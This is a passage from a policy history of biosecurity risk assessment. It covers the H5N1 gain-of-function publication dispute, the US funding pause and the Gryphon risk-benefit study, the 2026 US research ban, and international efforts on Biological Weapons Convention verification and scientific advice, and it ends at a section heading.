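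Export control is also poorly suited to publication. Van der Bruggen thought that a scientist publishing in a Dutch journal, and perhaps anywhere in the EU, would not formally need a licence, even though readers around the world might see the article within minutes. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, an American journal. The case for a licence might have been weaker if he had sent it to *Nature*, which is based in London, because Britain was then in the EU, but anyone intent on misuse could have read it just as easily. Conference talks and emails raise the same difficulty.

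The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to overturn the licence requirement. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013, so similar Dutch studies would need licences in future, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. Arms Control Law dates the decision to 15 July, while a Dutch presentation posted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), dates it to 22 June. The judges reasoned that the hospital had nothing to complain about because it had received its licence. They did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. The common view afterwards was that researchers still had to apply, and that anyone who objected should sue before applying.

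The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had suggested a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult on security questions at any stage of a project. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

### A review that came after the risk

By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the modified viruses were in freezers in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The board could still affect who learned the details, but it could not reduce the risk of a laboratory accident or theft, which came from the viruses themselves. The Geneva participants considered destroying the viruses but saw no purpose in it, given their value for research.

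Earlier, there had been several better chances to intervene. Expert panels had called for research on how influenza viruses become able to spread, and funding agencies had invited proposals. NIH agreed to fund Fouchier's project four or five years before the Malta conference. His laboratory upgraded its containment for the work, and van der Bruggen knew of no rule that Fouchier had broken. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the 2007 Dutch code of conduct and consulted the code when he began. Lemon and Relman's committee had hoped that such codes would make scientists notice danger. The Dutch code did lead Fouchier to consider the question, but he concluded that his project was acceptable.

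This project would have been easier to review at the start than the work on the Australian mouse virus, whose harmfulness surprised the people who made it. Fouchier's group was surprised that its experiment succeeded, but its proposal had asked whether the virus could gain the ability to spread between mammals. The Fink committee's 2004 list of seven classes of experiments of concern included those that would make a pathogen spread more easily or infect new kinds of host, so a reviewer with that list could have flagged the project from its title. Flagging it would not have meant refusing it, since NIH wanted the answer and a reviewer in 2007 would have had to weigh the same uncertain benefits as the board did in 2012. But at that stage the reviewer could have asked for a safer design or agreed with the researchers on how to publish, with little burden on anyone.

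Late reviewers have the advantage of knowing what the experiment found, while early reviewers have to guess. The board's reversal suggests how much this knowledge matters, since at least twelve members changed their minds about Fouchier's paper after several months and a rewritten manuscript. Van der Bruggen and his colleagues therefore wanted scientists to consider misuse when they applied for funding and again whenever the results or the political circumstances changed.

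Nobody has publicly linked an attack to either paper in the fourteen years since. That fits the majority's view that the data did not enable near-term misuse, but it would also fit the minority's view if nobody with the skill had wanted to try. The claimed benefit is easier to test by asking surveillance laboratories what they have done differently since 2012 because of the papers, but the board set no date for doing so.

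The board agreed that it had seen the work too late. In its March findings, it said that officials should identify such issues early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready for publication, and welcomed the review policy that the government had issued on the first day of the meeting. It also noted that no guidelines existed for deciding whether scientists should carry out "gain-of-function" experiments with influenza, which give a virus new or stronger properties. Ehrlich (2014) found in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such work.

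## The risk and benefit study of gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some of the experiments for which the NSABB had found no guidelines in 2012 (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause covered gain-of-function research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the viruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. Officials also asked researchers with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily. Disease surveillance, vaccine development and most work on natural strains could continue.

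That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had disclosed two accidents in which its staff sent dangerous material out of secure laboratories, thinking it was harmless. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who wanted such experiments stopped until someone had measured their risks, called the pause "really excellent news", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Many of the affected researchers did not know how to proceed.

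The government promised to lift the pause once it had a new policy, and planned three pieces of work to prepare that policy. The NSABB would advise on how to study the risks and benefits, and later recommend a policy. A contractor would carry out the study. The National Academies would hold public meetings in December 2014 on the technical questions and in March 2016 on the board's draft advice. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish in 2015, but they did not finish until December 2017.

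### Two estimates of the same risk

While the board was designing the study, scientists published their own estimates. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied three numbers, as in the risk formula. (Thomas Inglesby worked at a centre for health security in Baltimore.) The first was the chance that a laboratory worker would catch the virus, about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. This came from four infections reported over 2,044 laboratory-years in the high-containment rooms of American laboratories registered to hold select agents. The second was the chance that one infection would spread around the world, which they took from published models as 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying these two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance that one laboratory would start a pandemic in a given year.

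The third number was the death toll. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that 1 to 60 percent of those infected would die, with the higher figure taken from the recorded death rate for H5N1. They calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

Lipsitch and Inglesby first estimated that a pandemic, if one occurred, would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the range to between 20 million and 1.6 billion. The error in the lower figure could be detected from their original arithmetic, which gave 0.01 percent of 2 million as 2,000 instead of 200. The old figures still appear in *Gain-of-Function Research: Ethical Analysis*, a 2016 paper by the philosopher Michael Selgelid, who quotes another writer's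 summary of them.

Ron Fouchier, whose H5N1 paper had divided the NSABB, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same American accident records and adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory in Rotterdam. He calculated that an infection would occur among the laboratory's ten workers less than once in a million years, and that an infection would spread to anyone else less than once in 33 billion years.

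The upper ends of the two estimates' ranges differ by a factor of about 40 million. The gap comes from seven assumptions, and Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed most of them one by one in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

| Fouchier's assumption | Lowers the risk about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and risk should be counted per worker | 14 times | Nothing shows that virus laboratories have fewer accidents, and people with access spend very different amounts of time inside |
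| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs make his laboratory safer than most | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination protects the workers | 3 times | The vaccine may not work against a new strain, and the accident records already include vaccinated workers |
| Workers take antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| An infected worker who has had both gives off less virus | 100 times | 5 to 8 times is more likely |
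| Quarantine cuts the worker's contacts from about 100 people to one or none | 100 times | Somebody has to notice, and no data support the figure |
| The virus had adapted to laboratory animals and would spread less well in people | 2 times | Fouchier and others had earlier presented such results as a guide to the danger for people |

The first row contains a statistical mistake. Fouchier saw no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years and concluded that the rate was below one in 2,044, but zero infections would also be quite likely if the true rate were somewhat higher. The usual rule, which Lipsitch and Inglesby cite, puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of years observed. That gives 0.15 percent, hardly below the 0.2 percent that Fouchier was trying to improve on. The proper limit would be higher still, because many of those years came from laboratories that did not work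 with viruses.

Several of the other assumptions fail together if nobody notices the accident. Suppose that quarantine cuts the chance of spread a hundredfold, but that one infection in ten goes unnoticed. (The one in ten is invented.) The remaining chance of spread, as a share of the original, is:

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.11

Quarantine then lowers the risk about ninefold rather than a hundredfold. The CDC accidents were of this kind, because the people who received the material did not know they needed protection.

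Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories overstates the danger in an unusually careful one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an impartial assessor should allow for this. He also noted that natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. His critics' highest estimate from the select-agent records was a 0.1 percent chance per laboratory per year of causing a pandemic, which made a natural pandemic roughly thirty times as likely in any year as one from a particular laboratory. But they also estimated the chance at up to 0.6 percent a year for each full-time worker, based on accidents in NIH's own laboratories. At that rate, a natural pandemic was only about five times as likely as one caused by a single worker, and no more likely than one from a laboratory with ten. Fouchier's last assumption also weakened his argument. If results in animals are a poor guide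 to effects in people, the experiments are less dangerous, but they are also less useful for predicting which natural viruses threaten people, which was the main reason for doing them.

In April 2015, Klotz (2015) noted in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* that Fouchier had calculated an infection rate of one in a million per laboratory per year, while the rate from official records was two in a thousand. Fouchier (2015) answered that Dutch and American inspectors had found his laboratory's procedures appropriate. He added that many of the objections applied equally to work on natural viruses and so, in his opinion, did not justify restricting one line of research.

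### How Gryphon designed its study

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, to carry out the official study, and oversaw the work using the NSABB's framework of May 2015. Rocco Casagrande (2016) presented the results to the NSABB in January 2016, after eight months' work, in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. His team divided the problem into accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits, and used a different method for each.

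The team calculated the risk from accidents by multiplying the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that the outbreak would escape local control, and the worldwide consequences. They estimated the chance of infection with fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the failures that could have caused it. They simulated outbreaks with and without public health measures, and ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain numbers. Where the scientific literature lacked data, they interviewed laboratory staff, safety officers and public health workers. Only the researchers knew some details, such as how often they did particular experiments, so part of the evidence came from people whose work was under review.

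The study compared the risk of modified viruses with that of unmodified ones. The government had also asked for an absolute measure of the risk of an accident, but the team could not support one, as Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) later explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*. Human error was the main source of risk. In one set of scenarios, a person was about thirty times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the fan was to fail. The team found only one set of error rates measured in a biological setting, for animal bites to veterinary technicians, and took most of its rates from the nuclear and aerospace industries. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents and no reliable count of its high-containment laboratories.

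An analyst can compare the risks of two projects without knowing exactly how often laboratory workers make mistakes. If the chance of a serious mistake is somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a hundred a year, the risk of any single project is uncertain by a factor of ten. But if workers make mistakes at the same rate with a modified virus as with a natural one, that rate cancels when the analyst divides one risk by the other. The resulting ratio, like the Department of Homeland Security's relative scores, cannot show whether either project is safe enough. Ritterson and Casagrande admitted that the lack of absolute numbers had left the debate without an agreed baseline of acceptable risk.

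### What Gryphon found

Only a small minority of accidents with even the most contagious influenza viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. The team judged that a modified influenza virus would be more dangerous than any known natural strain if it spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected. Every other combination of properties the team considered carried less total risk than the natural 1918 virus. Casagrande warned that nobody could use results in animals to predict what would happen in human populations, so the team could say which property mattered but not whether a given experiment had produced it to a dangerous degree.

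For deliberate acts, the team calculated how often someone would have to attack or steal from a laboratory and infect people for the risk to equal that from accidents. This avoided estimating how likely such an act was, a problem that had troubled assessors since the 1990s. If the act secretly infected a member of the public, once every 50 to 200 years would be enough. An accident usually infects a laboratory worker, whose colleagues can watch for symptoms and isolate the patient, but an infected member of the public would have no such protection. Since comparable acts had happened more than once, the team concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety. With only a handful of cases on record, this is a reason to take theft seriously more than a measurement of its risk.

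For published information, the team counted a remaining risk only if a result would be useful to someone who meant harm and nobody had yet published a method for obtaining it. They concluded that little such risk remained for much of the research. This approach treats information as either public or secret, so it misses what a later paper can add to an earlier one. A clearer account of a known method may make it usable by people with less tacit knowledge.

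The team also assessed the benefits by comparison with alternatives. It contacted everyone who had published an argument for or against the research and asked whether a safer method could do the same job. It judged some gain-of-function experiments on coronaviruses essential, such as those used to develop laboratory animals for testing treatments and vaccines. For several other purposes, alternatives existed.

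Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* that critics had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and he limited his own comments to the chapter on accidents.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a later paper on how much to spend against the worst biological risks, nevertheless gives absolute figures. It attributes to Gryphon's report an estimate that accidents in American research of this kind have a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic each year. The paper doubles this to include misuse, which Gryphon had judged about as serious, and multiplies by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is a worldwide risk of 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. That range depends on accident data that Gryphon's own staff called grossly incomplete.

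### The board's advice and the 2017 framework

The NSABB weighed existing policy, Gryphon's results, the ethical analysis and the views of interested groups. Its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research*, issued in May 2016, concluded that most gain-of-function research needed no new oversight. It recommended extra review for a small subset that could produce a pathogen likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause severe disease. Gryphon had singled out a similar combination.

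The board wanted reviewers to consider such projects before the government funded them, and to ask whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work securely. The board thought some studies should not go ahead. It also urged the government to find ways to oversee privately funded research, and to create a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses, as Gryphon's staff had proposed.

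The White House guidance for agencies, published in January 2017, did not mention the database. That December the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework based on the guidance, and the pause ended after 38 months. Under the framework, a group of officials from several parts of the department would review proposals for research likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" and advise on whether to fund them. The framework applied only to research the department funded. Lipsitch thought that resuming the work could lead to an accidental pandemic, according to Harvard Chan School (2018).

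In 2018 the department approved two influenza projects, one in Fouchier's laboratory and one in that of Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had published the other H5N1 paper. It did not announce the approvals, which became public only in February 2019. The secrecy undid part of what three years of open meetings had achieved, because outsiders could not see how the reviewers had weighed the risks.

### The ban of 2026

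The 2024 policy, which merged the review of dual-use research with the 2017 arrangements, took effect only in May 2025, the same month as the executive order to revise or replace it. In June 2025 NIH suspended work that it thought might be dangerous gain-of-function research. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later.

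Earlier policies required officials to review risky experiments, but the new one forbids federal money for some of them. It defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes, most of which resemble the seven classes that Fink's committee listed for review in 2004. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, making it spread better and recreating one that has died out. The ban applies to projects that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of these outcomes, if the result could seriously damage society. The policy no longer relies on a list of microbes, so it covers the kind of research that the 2012 rules missed.

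Projects that only might lead to one of the outcomes can go ahead if a new independent body finds that they fall outside the ban. The policy also bars federal money for life-sciences research that involves "countries of concern" or institutions and people abroad that the government lists. Researchers and universities must certify their projects and can lose federal funding for up to five years if they break the rules. Companies without federal money remain exempt, although the policy encourages them to adopt similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping their work would take a new law.

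Computer-based research is mostly outside the ban, even if scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign institution or person takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House science office is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet, but the policy sets no date for the group's first meeting and does not require the group to report. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasted this with a call the month before from technology executives and scientists for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

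Scientists object mainly to the breadth of the definitions. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked what gap another committee would fill.

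The policy allows the development of vaccines and other essential medical products. But Gryphon had found that some gain-of-function experiments were necessary for that development, and adapting a virus to a laboratory animal can change which hosts it infects, one of the seven outcomes. The policy's effect on medicine therefore depends on how reviewers interpret phrases such as "substantial risk". The policy does not define these phrases numerically or create the accident database that would help to estimate the risks.

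Agencies have 90 days to set up the review body. The policy sets their deadline for issuing guidance at 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. The projects suspended as potentially dangerous remain on hold until then, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

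## Scientific assessments outside the United States, 1993 to 2018

In September 1993, a month after the Office of Technology Assessment published its casualty estimates, a group of government experts in Geneva finished studying whether scientific methods could reveal that a country was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Members of the treaty had requested the study. Over the next 25 years, most assessors outside the United States asked similar questions about what rules governments and scientists should follow and how to tell whether they did. They wrote comparatively little about who might attack.

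### Twenty-one ways to check on a treaty

The treaty's members created the group at their 1991 review conference, and it became known as VEREX, short for "verification experts". Any member could send specialists, who met four times in eighteen months under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador. According to VEREX's *Report* (1993), the specialists had to look for measures that could determine whether a country was making or keeping biological agents in types and amounts with no peaceful justification, or was making or keeping weapons to deliver them.

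The conference had also set the criteria. The experts were to consider how much information each measure gave, whether it could separate forbidden from permitted work, what it required in money and staff, and how it would affect research, industry and trade secrets. At the first session, delegations proposed 21 measures:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Monitoring information | Following publications and laws; collecting data on transfers and production; sharing information among governments |
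| Exchanging data | Declarations; notifications |
| Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; equipment on the ground |
| Inspection from off the site | Sampling; observation; auditing |
| Exchange visits | International arrangements |
| Inspection on the site | Interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination |
| Continuous monitoring | Instruments; resident staff |

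The group later revised the list. A rapporteur introduced each measure, and the experts discussed it until they all accepted a written evaluation. They concluded that no single measure could reliably establish whether a country was complying. Some measures could never separate forbidden from permitted work on their own.

The experts then examined five sample combinations, looking for cases where measures worked better or worse together than their separate merits suggested. They most often named declarations as useful alongside other measures, because an inspector can compare what a plant contains with what its government has declared.

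Combining two checks can reduce the number of false alarms but also make a real violation easier to miss. VEREX did not attempt a calculation of this effect, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose one of 1,000 laboratories hides a weapons programme, and a check has an 80 percent chance of flagging it but also flags 5 percent of the innocent ones, or about 50. If inspectors apply a second, independent check of the same quality to every flagged laboratory, only two or three innocent ones remain flagged, but the chance of catching the guilty one falls from 80 to 64 percent. The VEREX experts made the same point without numbers, writing that a combination of measures might make it easier to resolve doubts about compliance but might also add to the limitations of its parts.

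VEREX had little practical evidence. The Netherlands and Canada had jointly held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. The trials reassured companies, but because the hosts had nothing to hide, the trials could not show whether inspectors would find a concealed programme.

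The group agreed that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty and could be useful "to varying degrees" in raising confidence that members were complying. The experts did not say which measures were worth adopting, because every delegation had to accept the text. Their mandate also did not ask them to design a system.

### The end of the verification protocol

The terms set in 1991 let a majority of members call a conference on VEREX's report, and they did so in 1994, meeting that September. According to the BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994), a personal summary, delegates welcomed VEREX's work and saw the meeting as the first chance to bring political considerations to it. They created another group to draft a legally binding agreement. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the group's mandate, which called for measures that were reliable,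 cost-effective, non-discriminatory and as unintrusive as possible. Reliability conflicts with unintrusiveness, because an inspector who sees less of a plant learns less about it.

Tóth chaired these negotiations too, and in the spring of 2001 he offered members a complete draft protocol based on declarations, visits and investigations. That July the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and companies. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate altogether, and the review conference adjourned for a year. Members later settled for annual meetings on set topics.

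Mahley's first objection was partly right. Inspectors in Iraq after 1991 had much greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, and Iraq still hid most of its production until 1995. But the VEREX experts thought only that more openness would raise confidence, and never claimed that their measures would prove compliance. Supporters could add that a government that has to file declarations and receive visitors has more lies to keep consistent. The two sides were applying different standards, since quite a modest verification system can make cheating harder, but almost no affordable one will catch a determined cheat. On Mahley's second objection, VEREX had asked for further work on protecting commercial and national security secrets.

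### Doctors, lawyers and the Royal Society

The British Medical Association (BMA), the professional body for British doctors, studied biotechnology threats on its own initiative. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UK Doctors Warn of Genetic Weapons* (1997), a BMA study group under Vivienne Nathanson looked at how someone might misuse gene therapy, which treats disease by correcting patients' DNA. In January 1999 the association published a book, *Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity*, by Malcolm Dando, a peace studies scholar at the University of Bradford.

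Newspapers concentrated on the panel's forecast about ethnic weapons. The Independent reported its warning that weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups could become reality within ten years. In The Irish Times' *Genetic biological weapons predicted*, Dando said the new understanding of genes would allow "a vast range of new weaponry", which might include ethnic weapons.

Nobody had publicly identified such a weapon by 2009, and nobody has since. The panel said only that one "could" exist by then, so its absence does not refute the claim, but the panel's reasoning now looks weaker. Journalists at the time were reporting that people had about 100,000 genes, but the true figure is about 20,000. Geneticists also found that most human genetic variation lies within populations rather than between them, which makes a clear genetic boundary between ethnic groups doubtful.

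The BMA's main recommendation, that effective controls be in place within five to ten years, has held up better. The panel wanted the controls to include a way to verify the treaty, which it acknowledged might cost up to $100 million a year. The negotiators missed the five-to-ten-year deadline. By the time the BMA published a second volume in 2004, also by Dando, the verification protocol had been abandoned, and he placed more weight on what scientists and doctors could do themselves.

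The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had issued an appeal to governments and scientists under the same title in 2002. That September it invited government and independent experts to Montreux, where they discussed how to reinforce legal norms and what scientists and medical professionals should do, according to the ICRC's *Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity* (2002). The ICRC also brought draft elements for a declaration by governments. Both the BMA and the ICRC argued from professional duty and law, which would apply however unlikely an attack was, and neither tried to estimate that likelihood.

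The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, worked more directly to support the treaty. In September 2006, two months before a review conference, it joined the InterAcademy Panel, a worldwide network of science academies, and the International Council for Science in bringing scientists and policy specialists to London. The participants surveyed recent research and concluded that science was moving too fast for treaty members to review it only every five years. They suggested a standing panel of scientists as one remedy.

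### Beijing, Warsaw and the chemists

The academies repeated the exercise before the next review conference. In autumn 2010 the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosted a workshop in Beijing, organised with the InterAcademy Panel, the US National Research Council and two international unions of biologists. An international committee of the National Research Council then wrote a consensus study based on the workshop, *Life Sciences and Related Fields* (2011). The committee identified three trends: research was speeding up, capable laboratories were appearing in more countries, and engineers and computer scientists were joining biologists in the work.

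The committee also concluded that nothing it had examined fell outside the treaty's ban. Because the ban is defined by purpose, it covers almost any hostile use of biology, so this conclusion showed that the ban was broad but not that anyone could enforce it. The 2011 committee also thought that tacit knowledge still limited what many people could do with published methods.

The InterAcademy Panel, the Royal Society and the American and Polish academies held another meeting in Warsaw in September 2015, ahead of the 2016 conference. Their report reviewed several fields of biology and again urged members to replace the five-yearly review with something more regular. The same organisations had now given much the same advice three times. The overlap matters less than it did with the casualty estimates, because the advice depended little on disputed facts.

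The chemical weapons treaty already provided for the kind of scientific advisory board the academies were asking for. The board reports to the head of the organisation that monitors the treaty. In 2011 it set up a temporary working group on the convergence of chemistry and biology. Chemists were learning to make complicated biological molecules, and companies were using living cells to make chemicals that once needed a factory. The advisers feared that work on the border between the two fields might be covered by neither the chemical nor the biological weapons treaty.

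The working group met over two years and reported in 2014. The board's distinctive advice was about how to interpret the chemical treaty, which requires governments to declare certain chemicals "produced by synthesis". The board recommended counting production in living cells as synthesis. It also wanted specialists on the chemical and biological treaties to work together more closely, but the biological treaty had no equivalent board.

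From October 2014, the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical hazards, invited scientists, companies and arms-control officials to a meeting about every two years. Participants heard about new work in chemistry and biology and discussed what it might mean for the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions. The meeting reports summarise the discussions without ranking dangers or committing anyone to a conclusion. This suits an invitation-only meeting but gives later readers little to check.

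### Public health and the ethics of research

The World Health Organization (WHO) treated biotechnology threats as a public health issue. Its 2005 working paper, *Life science research: opportunities and risks for public health*, reviewed existing literature and policies to identify the issues for health ministries. *Responsible life sciences research for global health security*, guidance that WHO published in 2010 after consulting specialists from many countries, covered accidents, unethical research and deliberate misuse together. It recommended that countries invest in good research, ethics, and laboratory safety and security, and included a self-assessment questionnaire for laboratories. WHO expected each country to choose its own mix of measures, since a poor country with few laboratories could not copy the American system.

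This approach does not require estimates of probability, because storing samples properly reduces the danger of both theft and accident, whichever is greater. But it does not help a health ministry decide how much to spend, and self-assessment depends on laboratories reporting their own faults. WHO revised the framework in 2022 and has since developed an online tool that generates a risk score and priority actions for a country or institution, according to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

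National bodies mostly dealt with the conduct of researchers. In the Netherlands, the ministry of education and science asked the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences for a code of conduct on biosecurity, after members of the Biological Weapons Convention had discussed such codes in 2005. An academy working group studied existing codes, consulted researchers and officials, and produced a short code in 2007. The group asked scientists to consider misuse when they plan, publish and ship their work. Ron Fouchier consulted the code and went ahead with his influenza project, which showed the code's limits. The government then sought more advice from the academy, which in 2013 recommended assessing possible misuse throughout a project, with help from an independent commission that ministers later refused to create.

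After the same dispute, Germany's health and research ministries asked the German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body established by law, for an opinion. In May 2014 the council concluded that German rules dealt mainly with accidents and left a gap on misuse. It called for a law requiring scientists to consult a new national commission before beginning the most worrying research. Three weeks later the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, and the DFG, the country's main research funder, published recommendations that favored ethics committees at universities and institutes, with no new law.

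Germany did not pass the law, and many universities set up committees. The two proposals reflected the same disagreement as the American argument over the Fink report, and the scientists' organisations again preferred to govern themselves. The Ethics Council had less to lose from a law than a research funder did, which gives its recommendation some extra weight, but the funder knew better how much research a broad definition would delay.

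Israel's 2008 report, *Biotechnological Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is the exception. It has almost the same title as the Fink report and came from a joint committee of Israel's academy and National Security Council. The committee surveyed Israeli life scientists and found that many knew little about how their work could be misused. Parliament passed a law regulating research on listed disease agents the same year, so Israel moved from advice to legislation faster than the other countries. Israel has never joined the BWC, and its National Security Council helped run the study, so a report about treaty compliance would have made little sense.

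### Why terrorism stayed in the background

Much of the difference between these assessments comes from who requested them. VEREX could consider only what a "State party" might be doing, because a treaty binds governments. WHO works for health ministries, and the BMA and the academies write for members who already accept professional rules. In Washington, Congress and the security agencies paid for most of the work, and after the anthrax letters they wanted to know about attacks on Americans.

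The assessments also differed on the main danger. People who pressed for a stronger treaty after 2001 still thought state programmes were the biggest threat, and the Soviet programme was evidence for their view. Lemon and Relman's committee had noted that many developing countries were more concerned with natural epidemics.

The international bodies hardly examined whether a terrorist group could do the work, which the Gilmore panel had studied in 1999. American assessors gave less attention to what would keep other governments from starting weapons programmes, although a state has far more scientists and money than any terrorist group. Outside the United States, nobody published a national numerical estimate of likelihood like the Department of Homeland Security's. The international reports therefore avoided the arguments over probabilities, but readers cannot use them to compare one danger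 with another.

China and Russia took part mainly as treaty members. Neither has a well-known public assessment from these years comparable to the Fink report or the Royal Society's work. Readers elsewhere could easily have missed a study that was secret or written in Chinese or Russian, so the lack of a well-known one is weak evidence of how much work either government did. China hosted the Beijing workshop and in 2016 joined Pakistan in proposing a model code of conduct for biologists, which led to the Tianjin guidelines of 2021. Russia proposed a scientific advisory committee for the treaty in 2016. These proposals cover how scientists and diplomats should behave and do not assess who threatens whom.

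### Why the treaty still has no scientific body

The BWC's negotiators created no organisation for it in 1972, and its members added a three-person support unit only in 2006. Scientists from academies could advise the members, but the members did not have to respond. For a few years the members held short annual meetings of experts. The 2019 meeting on science and technology lasted two days, according to the BWC's *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019).

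In December 2022 the BWC review conference decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to review science and advise members, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). This wording committed members to designing the mechanism and left its creation for later. They assigned the design to a working group that also covers verification, assistance and several other subjects and makes every decision by consensus.

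Delegates have since agreed on much of the structure. UNIDIR describes a hybrid, with a large group open to all members and a small reporting committee that does the technical work. Like the 25 members of the chemical treaty's board, the committee's experts would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. In August 2026 delegates agreed that the large group would report to members every year, with a compilation for each review conference, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie.

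The phrase "by consensus" is still in dispute. In a United Nations transcript, the chairman asked whether Russia could accept all of a paragraph except those words, and Russia broadly agreed. The words matter because a body that can report only by consensus lets any participant block unwelcome findings. At a UNIDIR discussion that August, people with experience of other advisory bodies said that recording dissent openly was often more useful. The NSABB did this in 2012 with its split vote on Fouchier's paper.

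Agreement on how scientists should advise the treaty is not enough to create the scientific body, which also depends on an older dispute about trade. Developing countries want a second mechanism to promote cooperation and assistance, and delegates have deliberately written the two decisions to match. The second mechanism raises the issue of export controls, which some importing countries want to challenge and exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves. NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, lists transfer controls among the deeply contested issues in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

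Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, while most other delegations broadly support the draft, according to CBW Events. The United States has also caused difficulties. It questioned references to legally binding measures, opposed letting donors that are not treaty members, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund, and was the only delegation to decline a compromise on how to describe the geographical spread of experts. It also proposed deleting a sentence about the Tianjin guidelines, but China wanted to keep the sentence.

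By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft text. That figure is a poor measure of how close they are to a deal, since the remaining passages include those postponed for lack of agreement. Five negotiating days are left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie reports that individual delegates are already wondering whether another forum might work better. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no clause on cooperation to balance against scientific advice.

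If the working group agrees, the next review conference, in 2027, could create the body. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wants the group to find a way for that conference to put the decisions into effect at once. Otherwise members may have to wait until the following conference, in 2032.

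## The 2018 ranking of synthetic-biology capabilities

In 2016 the US Department of Defense asked the National Academies how much it should worry about synthetic biology. Lemon and Relman's committee had declined to rank future threats ten years earlier, but the new committee agreed to try. In *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (June 2018), it sorted twelve capabilities, or things someone might do with synthetic biology, into five levels of concern.

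### The request

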